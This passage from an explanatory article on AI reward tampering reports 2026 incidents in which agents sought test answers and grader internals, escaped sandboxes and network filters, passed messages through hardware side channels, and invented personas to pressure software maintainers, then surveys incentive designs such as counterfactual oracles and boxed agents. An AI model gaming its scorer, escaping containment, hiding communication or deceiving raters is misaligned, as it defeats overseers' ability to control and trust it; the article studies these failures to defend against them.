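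A July test at the institute involved other people more than the other cases did. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 got stuck on a hacking exercise, submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, and invented online personas to press the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainers refused, and the run ended when its time ran out. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its usual security safeguards, so no sandbox failed, and the only boundary the model crossed was the permitted scope of the exercise.

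OpenAI explains that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The fictional target of one exercise had the same name as a real website. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI says the model attacked the real site because it thought the site was part of the exercise.

In the table, a case counts as aimed at the score if the agents went after test answers, a ready-made solution or the workings of their grader.

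| Case | What the agents sought | Boundary that failed | Aimed at the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Benchmark answers and the workings of the scorer | Sandbox and network controls | Yes |
| German wiki | Test answers and ways round restrictions | A limit to reading the web | Yes, in part |
| Software package in training | The original program, to copy | Testing interface | Yes |
| Claude and the answer key | Test answers | Encryption | Yes |
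| OpenAI, 20 September | Outside help with a search task | Network filter | Arguable |
| UK AI Security Institute | A way to complete a hacking exercise | Permitted scope only | No sign of it |
| Irregular | Hidden information in a simulated exercise | None was in place, by mistake | No |

Only the Hugging Face agents are known to have tried to falsify their scorer's input. Most of the other agents that tried to raise their scores looked for answers, which is a failure of secrecy and leaves the reward process intact. The cases are therefore better evidence about sandboxes in general than about reward tampering. The two are connected, however, because an agent that can get out of its sandbox to look for answers may also be able to reach the machines that grade it.

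### The September pause

According to 凤凰网, the incident of 20 September began during an ordinary training task unrelated to security. An internal research model had to identify a person from clues in a blog. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

The agent was looking for help with its assigned question, and there is no reported evidence that it tried to reach its grader. But if the chatbot had supplied the answer, training would have rewarded the agent for getting past the filter.

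An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer responded about three minutes later. The automatic stop then did not work as intended, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before staff ended it. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

### An offline copy of the web

On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had rebuilt its training environment. Its models had been practising on the live internet, and Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that they now use a stored copy. They can still search and browse, but they can't affect real websites or the people who run them. Anthropic has similarly turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

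The new environment runs each agent's programs in a restricted container, which limits the files and processes they can reach. The container sits inside a small virtual machine with its own operating system, so an agent that escapes the container still has to escape the virtual machine. Firewalls and access controls surround the physical server.

OpenAI then had its strongest models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber, attack these defences. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI told the models to look for weaknesses and make unauthorised connections, and gave them the source code, the configuration and information about known flaws, according to *Agent是关不住的* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

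Some of the attacking models escaped their virtual machines, and some gained limited access to the internet. Others used side channels in shared hardware to pass messages between tasks that had no network connection and no shared writable files. seL4's engineers have been unable to close such channels completely on ordinary processors.

凤凰网 notes that in most of the side-channel tests, the researchers suggested which channel to use or supplied a code for the messages. In one test, the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest themselves. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use. The tests show that the channels existed and that capable models could use them when told to, but not that an agent in training would find one unprompted.

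A slow channel between two tasks could carry test answers, which are often short, but it could not change a score. That would require influence over the grader.

OpenAI repaired the flaws, contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and added detectors for hidden communication. Kitson reports that OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security, but warns that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about yet. METR and Redwood Research had tested an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August. They found flaws that could have let hundreds of an agent's recent actions go unexamined, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked those fixes.

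### Why some connections remain

The company has not sealed the system completely because, according to Kitson, some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) lists connections for performance measurements, logs and identity checks. In the red-team tests, agents got outside through the measurement service, a connection that helped staff supervise them.

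The causal argument gives a different reason to expect that a route will remain. A determined engineer might eliminate the outside connections, perhaps by moving every supporting service inside the sealed area or by letting data flow only outwards, but the agent's work would still be linked to its grade. OpenAI's explanation shows that complete isolation is hard to run in practice, but not whether it would be enough to prevent reward tampering.

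Anthropic describes a case that comes closer to the premise that any channel that allows useful work also allows misuse. Its Claude Cowork product runs in a virtual machine that has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to send a user's documents to an attacker's account on those same servers. Anthropic says the sandbox "worked perfectly" and the data was still exfiltrated, because the servers were on the filter's list of allowed destinations.

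Anthropic then changed the filter to accept only requests carrying the session's own credentials. The connection still works but no longer permits that particular misuse. So the premise was true of the connection as Anthropic first built it, but engineers could restrict the connection further once they knew what to look for.

### Bad engineering or better agents?

Much of what went wrong in 2026 was ordinary misconfiguration. Irregular's models were online by mistake. OpenAI had given many agents the same password to the package service, and the agents used it to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

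Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is similarly critical in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He says he tries not to work on AI and is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He points out that an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May and did nothing, and that when the company rebuilt the service in July, it left unpatched a flaw that had been public for weeks. He also thinks the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents on public websites.

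Anthropic's experience with its own products also supports the engineering explanation. The widely used isolation software in them has been dependable, and the part that failed was a filter the company wrote itself. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is usually the one you built yourself. If so, laboratories could avoid many failures by using well-tested components and building fewer of their own.

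Better maintenance would not have prevented everything, though. The agents at OpenAI found several flaws in the package service that its developer didn't know about, so no patches existed for them. When OpenAI closed one set of routes, the agents found another within days. Engineers designed the rebuilt system with these attacks in mind, but models given its source code could still find holes in it.

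There is also some direct evidence that models' behavior has changed between generations. OpenAI wrote in July that its previous models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside it. Anthropic says more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal.

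Part of this change is in what the models attempt, rather than in how skilled they are. If a sandbox holds only because the agent gives up at the first obstacle, the opportunities for tampering are still there. Instructions also matter. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises its infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

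None of these reports tests a series of models against the same sandbox, with the same instructions and the same amount of computing, so none can show that isolation weakens as capability grows. Capability also helps the defenders, since OpenAI's own models found the holes that its engineers then closed. The engineering failures probably explain how far the agents got and why it took so long to stop them. They explain less well why new routes kept turning up after repairs, and on that point the worry about capability seems justified. OpenAI now seems to accept that sandboxes need support. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing alongside alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful actions.

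### Rates and causes

Any estimate from these reports of how often agents break out depends on the total used as the denominator. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the Hugging Face message board, of which 700 joined the attack. Redwood Research says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those experiments, so at most 6 per cent used the board and 3.5 per cent attacked. Of the agents that used the board, 58 per cent attacked. OpenAI's wider investigation covered more than 7 billion agent runs, according to Arent's notes on a talk by two of its staff. That is about one attacker for every 10 million runs.

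We can't predict from these figures what the next agent will do. Most of the 7 billion runs probably didn't have both an impossible task and a usable way out. The 700 attackers weren't independent cases, because they shared what they found. An agent that would have discovered nothing alone could follow instructions on the board. Incident reports also leave out the environments that held, and may leave out some that failed.

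The causes are uncertain too. OpenAI lists four behaviours that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. All four were present together, so it is impossible to tell from this incident which mattered most. OpenAI says only that the habits reinforced in training "may have contributed". Wijk and colleagues say little about training because their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training.

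The UK AI Security Institute replayed the case with the invented personas, using summaries that made it increasingly clear that the targets were real people with no connection to the test. 凤凰网 reports that the model almost always attacked when it was continuing the task. When the institute asked it about the same behaviour in separate runs, it increasingly acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and harmful as the summaries became clearer. The institute suspects motivated reasoning, in which the model favours explanations that let it carry on, such as that the target is only simulated. But it warns that the model's written reasoning can't show whether those explanations led to the attack or justified it afterwards.

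## Theory: designs under which tampering does not pay

OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used in July 2026, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for others. Another kind of defence changes the agent's objective so that the agent gains nothing by tampering, even when a route is open.

In a causal influence diagram, an agent can gain from tampering only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through the reward process to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain from its decision to its reward passes through that outcome. A sandbox is meant to cut the chain between the agent's actions and its reward process, while incentive designs cut it between the reward process and whatever the agent is maximising.

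### Scoring the future with today's rule

At step k, a standard agent chooses its actions to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ), summed over the later steps t = k+1, …, m

where Sₜ is again the state of the world and Θᴿₜ the scoring rule in force at step t, so changing a later rule can pay. Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Current-reward-function optimisation, as they call it, replaces the sum with

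Σ R(Sₜ; Θᴿₖ)

Only a subscript has changed. The agent predicts which states each plan would lead to and scores them all with its current rule. It can't affect that rule, which is already in place before the agent acts.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a standard agent earned 3 per step by changing the diamond parameter and bringing in all three objects. Under the new objective, the same plan is worth 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 because the faulty starting rule still penalises the diamond. Bringing in only the two rocks is worth 2. The agent can step on the parameter tile as easily as before, but it gains nothing under this objective by doing so.

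What it does about the user, who would correct the faulty rule, depends on a further choice. An agent whose rule changes halfway may undo its own work, for instance by pushing rocks out of the goal area to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning when this can happen:

| Variant | How it plans | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Considers changes to its rule | Predicts that after a change it will pursue the new rule | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks |
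| Ignores changes to its rule | Plans as if it would follow today's rule to the end | Meets the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |

An agent of the first kind has reason to protect its rule, because with a different rule it would later collect things it now regards as wrong. Protecting the rule is useful if the rule is right and the danger is accidental damage. In the grid, the rule is wrong, and protecting it leads the agent to tamper by avoiding the user.

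An agent of the second kind is indifferent to correction, because its design removes the reason to resist correction without adding a reason to seek it. The agent meets the user because the user is on its way, and it has no reason to detour around them. If the user stood in a far corner of the board, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks.

Everitt and colleagues show from the diagram that this second agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if two assumptions hold. First, the score for a future state depends only on that state, not on which reward function is in force at the time. Second, the stored reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. The agent that considers changes needs a third assumption, that its reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Without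 it, the agent might edit the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

Privacy looks like the weakest of these. Suppose the operators read each agent's stored rule and give extra running time to any agent whose rule rewards tidiness. An agent that currently values rocks then has reason to add a reward for tidiness to tomorrow's rule, because the extra time would let it get more rocks. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case where an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

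The design also needs a scoring rule that can score imagined states. A verifier can do this for the predicted contents of a folder. A human rater can't score the thousands of imagined outcomes that planning may involve, so a reward model would have to replace the rater. Developers also don't get this objective by default, because language models are usually trained by reinforcing whole attempts according to whatever reward arrived, which optimizes the first sum.

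### Faked evidence

Fixing the scoring rule doesn't help against input tampering, because the agent corrupts the rule's inputs rather than the rule itself. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies.

One design lets the scoring rule see the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, the rule can reward only that sequence. In the grid where the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, the rule would reward it for moving one step up, moving one step right and stopping. But designers who could write such a rule could have programmed those steps directly.

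The other remedy, proposed by Bill Hibbard, scores the agent's beliefs:

Rₜ = R(Bₜ; Θᴿ)

Bₜ is the internal summary of past experience that the agent uses to predict its next observations. The fake diamonds in the grid can come off again, so the agent has to keep track of where the real diamond is to predict what it will observe. A rule based on this part of the agent's beliefs gives no credit for the fakes.

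This works only if the rule matches how the agent represents its beliefs. One predictive model might represent being 90 per cent sure of state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring rule written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour in an agent that used the second. Also, if an agent's observations never reveal whether it has finished the task, its beliefs won't reveal this either.

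### Learning a goal without steering it

So far the agent has had a scoring rule, good or bad. An agent that is still learning what people want can also make its task easier by steering the learning towards a goal that is easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and accepts the first answer. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who aims to be a banker, while becoming a doctor is worth only 1 to a child who aims to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

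They call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with. Ruling this out isn't enough to prevent manipulation. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if the side it plays wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each reward function has a 50 per cent chance with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it then earns its reward by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

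A stronger condition excludes this. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ

Here h is everything the agent has done and observed. The agent's actions affect h, and so how much it knows about which environment it is in, but they don't affect which environment that is. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know what they think, the child can find out by asking either of them, but can't change the answer by choosing which one to ask.

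Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by defining the goal in terms of what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. In their example, an agent is told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write and put in an envelope in an hour's time, so it can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise what somebody *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, it can still put a note in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so because the note is no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

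The researchers tested this with Q-learning in a small grid, running each set-up 1,000 times. The agent can collect money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and the father is nearer than the mother. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, which they also treat as the correct goal.

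| Parents' answers | Agent | What it learns to do | Reward as the agent counts it | Reward under the correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "banker" from the mother, "doctor" from the father | Standard | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | Counterfactual | Goes straight to the money | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Always "doctor" from both | Standard | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
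| | Counterfactual | Goes straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Standard | Asks the father and acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| | Counterfactual | Asks the mother and acts on her answer | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When both parents always say "doctor", the standard agent behaves much like the agent that walks around its user in the grid of rocks and diamonds. Until it asks someone, it treats the two careers as equally likely, so it values a 50% chance of 10 more than a certain reward of 1.

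Riggable learning can also make an agent sacrifice reward needlessly. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother carries an extra penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that earns a total of 9 instead of 1, even though asking her gives less reward than asking the father under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward in this way, and that every riggable process would lead an agent to do so under some relabelling of its reward functions.

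*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a more everyday example. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. It is rewarded for serving people with wristbands, with a small chance of a penalty if a human checks a guest and finds a mistake. Giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough earns it about 0.50 per guest, while giving them to everybody earns 0.99. The robot can therefore corrupt the standard by which its later work is judged using only permitted actions. The counterfactual remedy rewards it for serving guests who would have had a wristband if it had checked everybody's identity card, so giving a teenager a wristband adds nothing to its expected reward.

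Everitt and colleagues apply the same construction to the rocks and diamonds example. Their default policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have corrected the rule if it had followed this policy, so it gathers diamonds. It may still have an incentive to learn more about what the user would have said. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could do it by forcefully interrogating the user.

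The prediction is the weakest part of this design. The agent has to infer what people would have said in a world that didn't happen, since no record of it exists. Everitt and colleagues assume that people's feedback arises in the same stable way in the actual world and the hypothetical one. That assumption is plausible for an identity check, but much less so for a rater whose opinions have changed over months of reading an agent's output.

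The design also gives users less control, because the agent may ignore a correction they wouldn't have made under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores the possibility that people will replace the learning process. Users could then switch the agent to a fixed rule if the learning went wrong, and it would have no reason to stop them.

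### Leaving some effects out of the account

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise these designs. They divide the world into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, which is both hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are one example, and the stored reward function is another, because a reward function that the agent has altered may no longer penalise the alteration. The agent then values an action a at

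U(a, Z_ā)

This is the reward that would follow if the ordinary part of the world responded to the action a, while the delicate part Z developed as it would have under a default action ā. The agent receives credit for all the effects of its action except those that occur through Z.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but somebody is standing on the path beside a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate, the agent evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It adapts to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no incentive to cause them.

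Farquhar and colleagues show that current-reward-function optimisation is the special case in which Z is the reward function, frozen at its present value, and that counterfactual reward functions are the case in which Z develops as it would have under the default policy. They also include decoupled approval, in which people give feedback on an action other than the one the agent takes.

This objective is hard to calculate because no experiment can measure it beyond a single step, however many trials are run. Measuring it would require the ordinary part of the world to respond to one action while the delicate part responds to another, but the two parts affect each other at the next step. Designers can calculate the objective in a simulator, but in the real world they need further assumptions or have to approximate it.

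Even if an agent's calculation perfectly ignores its influence on Z, its actions may still affect Z greatly as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require Z to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at Z seldom damage it. They compare Z to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but survives being dropped or used as a mallet.

They tested the objective in the simulated news service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built, treating users' interests as delicate. It slowed the drift in those interests without meaningfully reducing prediction accuracy, and it added less than 15 per cent to training time. But the drift continued, because even random recommendations change what users like in this simulation. Users' interests are therefore unstable by construction, and removing the incentive to change them only slows the drift. Krueger's own remedy, moving systems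 between copies of the environment, looked effective at first, apparently because it slowed learning, but it ended with more drift.

For a chatbot rewarded by a human rater, the rater's beliefs are an obvious choice for the delicate part, but a correct and useful answer also earns approval by changing those beliefs. Ignoring every effect that passes through them would remove the reward for honest work as well as for deceit. Designers would have to separate the beliefs an answer should change from those it shouldn't, which again requires deciding what counts as improper influence. Farquhar and colleagues accept that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

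### An Oracle rewarded only for unread answers

Two other designs combine a changed objective with physical isolation. The first is the counterfactual Oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke propose for an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume the worst about its abilities, including that at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to release it from isolation.

Before anyone sees an answer, a random draw decides what happens to it. Usually the Oracle receives a reward of 0, the system shuts it down, and people then read what it wrote. Occasionally there is an "erasure". Nobody reads the answer, and an automatic judge waits for the facts to emerge and scores it against them. The reward is

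R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the Oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². An answer that manipulates its readers can work only if somebody reads it, and in that case the reward is already fixed at 0. The Oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a more general version of this in their paper on indifference. Suppose an agent receives a constant reward c whenever an event Z happens, and can't change the probability p of that event. A plan is then worth

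p × c + (1 − p) × V

where V is the plan's value if Z doesn't happen. The agent's choices affect only V, so it ranks its plans exactly as it would if it thought Z impossible. The Oracle knows that people will probably read its answer, and answers as if they never will.

In their experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the counterfactual Oracle learns to predict 6, and if investors read this, the company makes 7.8. An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that investors do read would have answered 10.5, which would be exactly right only because the Oracle had predicted it (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

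The drawback of removing this incentive is that the forecast describes a world slightly different from the real one. Training is also slow, because the Oracle learns only when an answer is erased. If 1 per cent of answers are erased, it gets one training signal per 100 questions on average.

The design relies on isolation to keep the erased answer unread, the random draw beyond the Oracle's influence, and the automatic judge safe from manipulation. A short program that compares two numbers may well resist manipulation, but a judge that had to assess an essay would be much harder to trust, so the design suits questions with measurable answers. The measurement must also take place when the Oracle's answer is erased. For example, an Oracle asked whether a medical treatment works will give a useful answer only if doctors still test the treatment in that case.

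For a simple numerical question, the design may fail first because of what people do after an erasure. They still want the answer, so they will be tempted to ask a second Oracle. If the first Oracle anticipates this, it will predict a world in which people have read the second Oracle's answer, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this can make the whole design fail. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the Oracle uses for planning. No real answer is lost, but the Oracle then depends on how well that imagined world is built.

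### A rater sealed in with the agent

Many tasks need a person to judge the result. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, put that person in a sealed room with the agent's computer. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn 0. The agent is myopic, meaning it chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.

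While the door is closed, nothing the agent does can affect the outside world, and the episode's rewards are final by the time the operator leaves. The agent could still persuade the operator to do something outside, and might foresee exactly what would follow, but no outside event can increase the total reward it is maximising. The room therefore only has to delay outside influence until it can no longer affect that reward.

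This argument describes the real causal structure, but the agent acts on the structure it believes in. The agent may not be able to tell from experience whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number in a certain memory cell, as with the camera in Cohen's thought experiment. Cohen and colleagues warn that an agent that believed the latter might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would change the cell. They conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself guarantee a well-behaved agent.

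Their solution is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. Each model is a program with a limited working memory of ℓ cells for use during episodes and an unlimited one for use between them. The agent's initial confidence in a model is proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

A model in which outside events affect the current rewards needs extra cells to track those events during the episode. If β is 0.5, 20 extra cells reduce the model's initial weight by a factor of about a million. A model in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens doesn't need these cells, so it avoids the reduction.

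Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. Their safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the agent always uses a benign model) = 1

If the penalty on memory is severe enough, the agent will almost certainly reach a point after which it always plans as if outside influence were useless. A companion theorem on usefulness shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor takes over in some episodes, but less and less often.

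The safety theorem rests on these assumptions:

1. The true description of the world is among the models the agent considers.
2. Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one.
3. Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.
4. The room lets no information out while the door is closed.

The first assumption is an obstacle to building the agent, which would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call their algorithm "wildly intractable" and offer it as a guide for designing practical systems. As preliminary support for the second assumption, they looked at successful programs for ten standard learning tasks and found that larger environments tended to go with larger networks. They present this only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

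The theorem also concerns the long run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which restates the result, has only informal arguments about the period before the agent settles on a benign model. The main one is that well before an agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, it should learn that opening the door ends its rewards.

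For the fourth assumption, Cohen and colleagues sketch a design for a room. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, a second near-vacuum and another concrete shell, all inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. They also consider whether the operator could signal to the outside by moving about and blocking neutrinos, but dismiss this because a typical person stops about one neutrino every few years. They think a nation or a large company could afford the room.

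None of this protects the operator from the agent. The operator reads the agent's answer and then types the reward, so the agent has reason to make the answer convincing, but to make it correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering includes deceiving the operator about the work, and the agent in the box has the opportunity and incentive to do that.

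Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is tolerable, because an agent with no goals outside the room leaves people free to discover their mistakes and try again. A team could go in, ask for the best argument against the agent's last proposal, and become better judges with each round. This is reasonable if people find the errors before they cause serious harm. It is less reassuring for work that people can't check afterwards, given how often Wen and colleagues' raters accepted wrong answers.

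They worry more about blackmail. An agent that doesn't care about the outside world could threaten to damage it unless the operator gives a high reward. But the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving.

### Why each defence needs the other

The privacy assumption also requires isolation, but in the opposite direction from usual. Engineers normally isolate a scoring rule so that the agent's actions can't affect it. Privacy requires that the stored rule affect the rest of the world only by guiding what the agent does. In computer security terms, the usual isolation protects the rule's integrity, while privacy is closer to confidentiality. A verified kernel could enforce much of this privacy, but a timing channel could break it.

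Supervision can break it too, because operators who inspect the stored rule and act on what they find create an arrow from the rule to the world. They have good reasons to inspect it, since a faulty rule is dangerous even without tampering. But they can avoid reacting in ways that an agent could exploit, for instance by repairing a suspicious rule without giving the agent more time or resources.

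The other designs depend on isolation in different ways. The Oracle needs a protected judge, and the boxed agent needs a room that stays secure until the episode ends. Path-specific objectives need the delicate part of the world to survive side effects. Farquhar and colleagues think this stability is a more reasonable assumption for systems that engineers can isolate, such as the stored reward function. Engineers cannot isolate a rater's opinions while the rater is reading the agent's work.

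Restrictions, in turn, depend on incentives. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal limits an Oracle to a list of answers, each known to be safe. Suppose people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but need one of 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two Oracles for 5 bits each. If neither gets its reward until both have answered, the two can gain by each contributing half of a dangerous message. If people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the first Oracle gains nothing by contributing to such a message. Whether the same 5-bit limit keeps people safe therefore depends on when the Oracles are rewarded.

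Farquhar and colleagues borrow a distinction from computing between protecting a system against accidents and protecting it against intruders. Making users type out a full command before they delete a project prevents accidents but won't stop an intruder, whereas a password helps against both. Incentive design could reduce what a sandbox has to withstand. If an agent can get more reward by tampering, its sandbox has to withstand something like an intruder, who will keep looking for the one flaw the builders missed. If tampering brings no extra reward, the sandbox has to withstand only accidents, and training won't reinforce them.

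That lighter burden depends on the agent pursuing the objective its designers wrote down. The incentive results apply to agents that are optimal for a stated objective, and Everitt and colleagues leave aside what a trained system learns to pursue. A neural network trained on one of these objectives might still pick up a habit of skipping tests, or carry over an interest in its grader from earlier training. The design would then contain no incentive to tamper, but the behaviour would remain, and only the restrictions would limit it.

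## Experiments testing those designs

An objective that removes the incentive to tamper in theory can still fail when an algorithm has to learn it from feedback that the agent can corrupt. Researchers have tested this in settings where tampering or cheating was always possible. They have also tried to change what a model learns from cheating, or how it tends to act. A theorem from 2017 proves a limit on what any agent can achieve when its reward may be false.

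### When the observed reward may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward in a state s from the reward that the agent observes there:

r̂(s) = C_s(ṙ(s))

Here ṙ is the true reward, r̂ is the observed one, and C_s describes how state s distorts it. In most states C_s changes nothing. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C_s turns every true reward into the maximum of 1. The measure of an agent's performance is its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best possible policy for that world.

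If any distortion is possible, no agent can guarantee a worst-case regret below half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true rewards are 1 − ṙ but the distortion makes the observed rewards identical. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects G over t steps in one, it collects t − G in the other. Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the first world and m the least. The best policy in the mirror world then collects t − m, and the agent's two regrets add up to

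(M − G) + ((t − m) − (t − G)) = M − m

So at least one of them must be at least half of M − m, the regret of the worst policy. The robot is no safer if it leaves the shower to bake cakes, because it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is false and the reward for showering is genuine.

The theorem allows distortions so arbitrary that the observed reward carries no information, which makes it less discouraging than it sounds. But limiting the distortion to a few states doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider easy worlds, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, many states offer a good reward, and as few as two are corrupt. A standard reward maximiser can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that nobody has made safe. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observed reward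 only as evidence about the true one can do equally badly, because nothing it observes reveals which states are corrupt.

Feedback about other states can reveal this. A standard agent learns the reward for showering only in the shower, where the sensor is broken, but somebody in the kitchen could tell the robot what showering is worth. The paper proves that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, where at most q states are corrupt. If at most three are corrupt, reports from seven states are enough, because at least four will be right and agree.

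The proof applies better to broken sensors than to misled people, because it assumes that the distortion depends on where the agent receives a report and that most places are free of it. If an agent's output has persuaded all its raters of the same falsehood, a majority vote among them will confirm it.

An agent without extra feedback can limit the damage by optimising less hard. With quantilisation, it picks at random from all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, this keeps average regret in the easy worlds to about 0.06. The method gives up some reward everywhere, and its guarantee depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones.

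### A reward made of movable blocks

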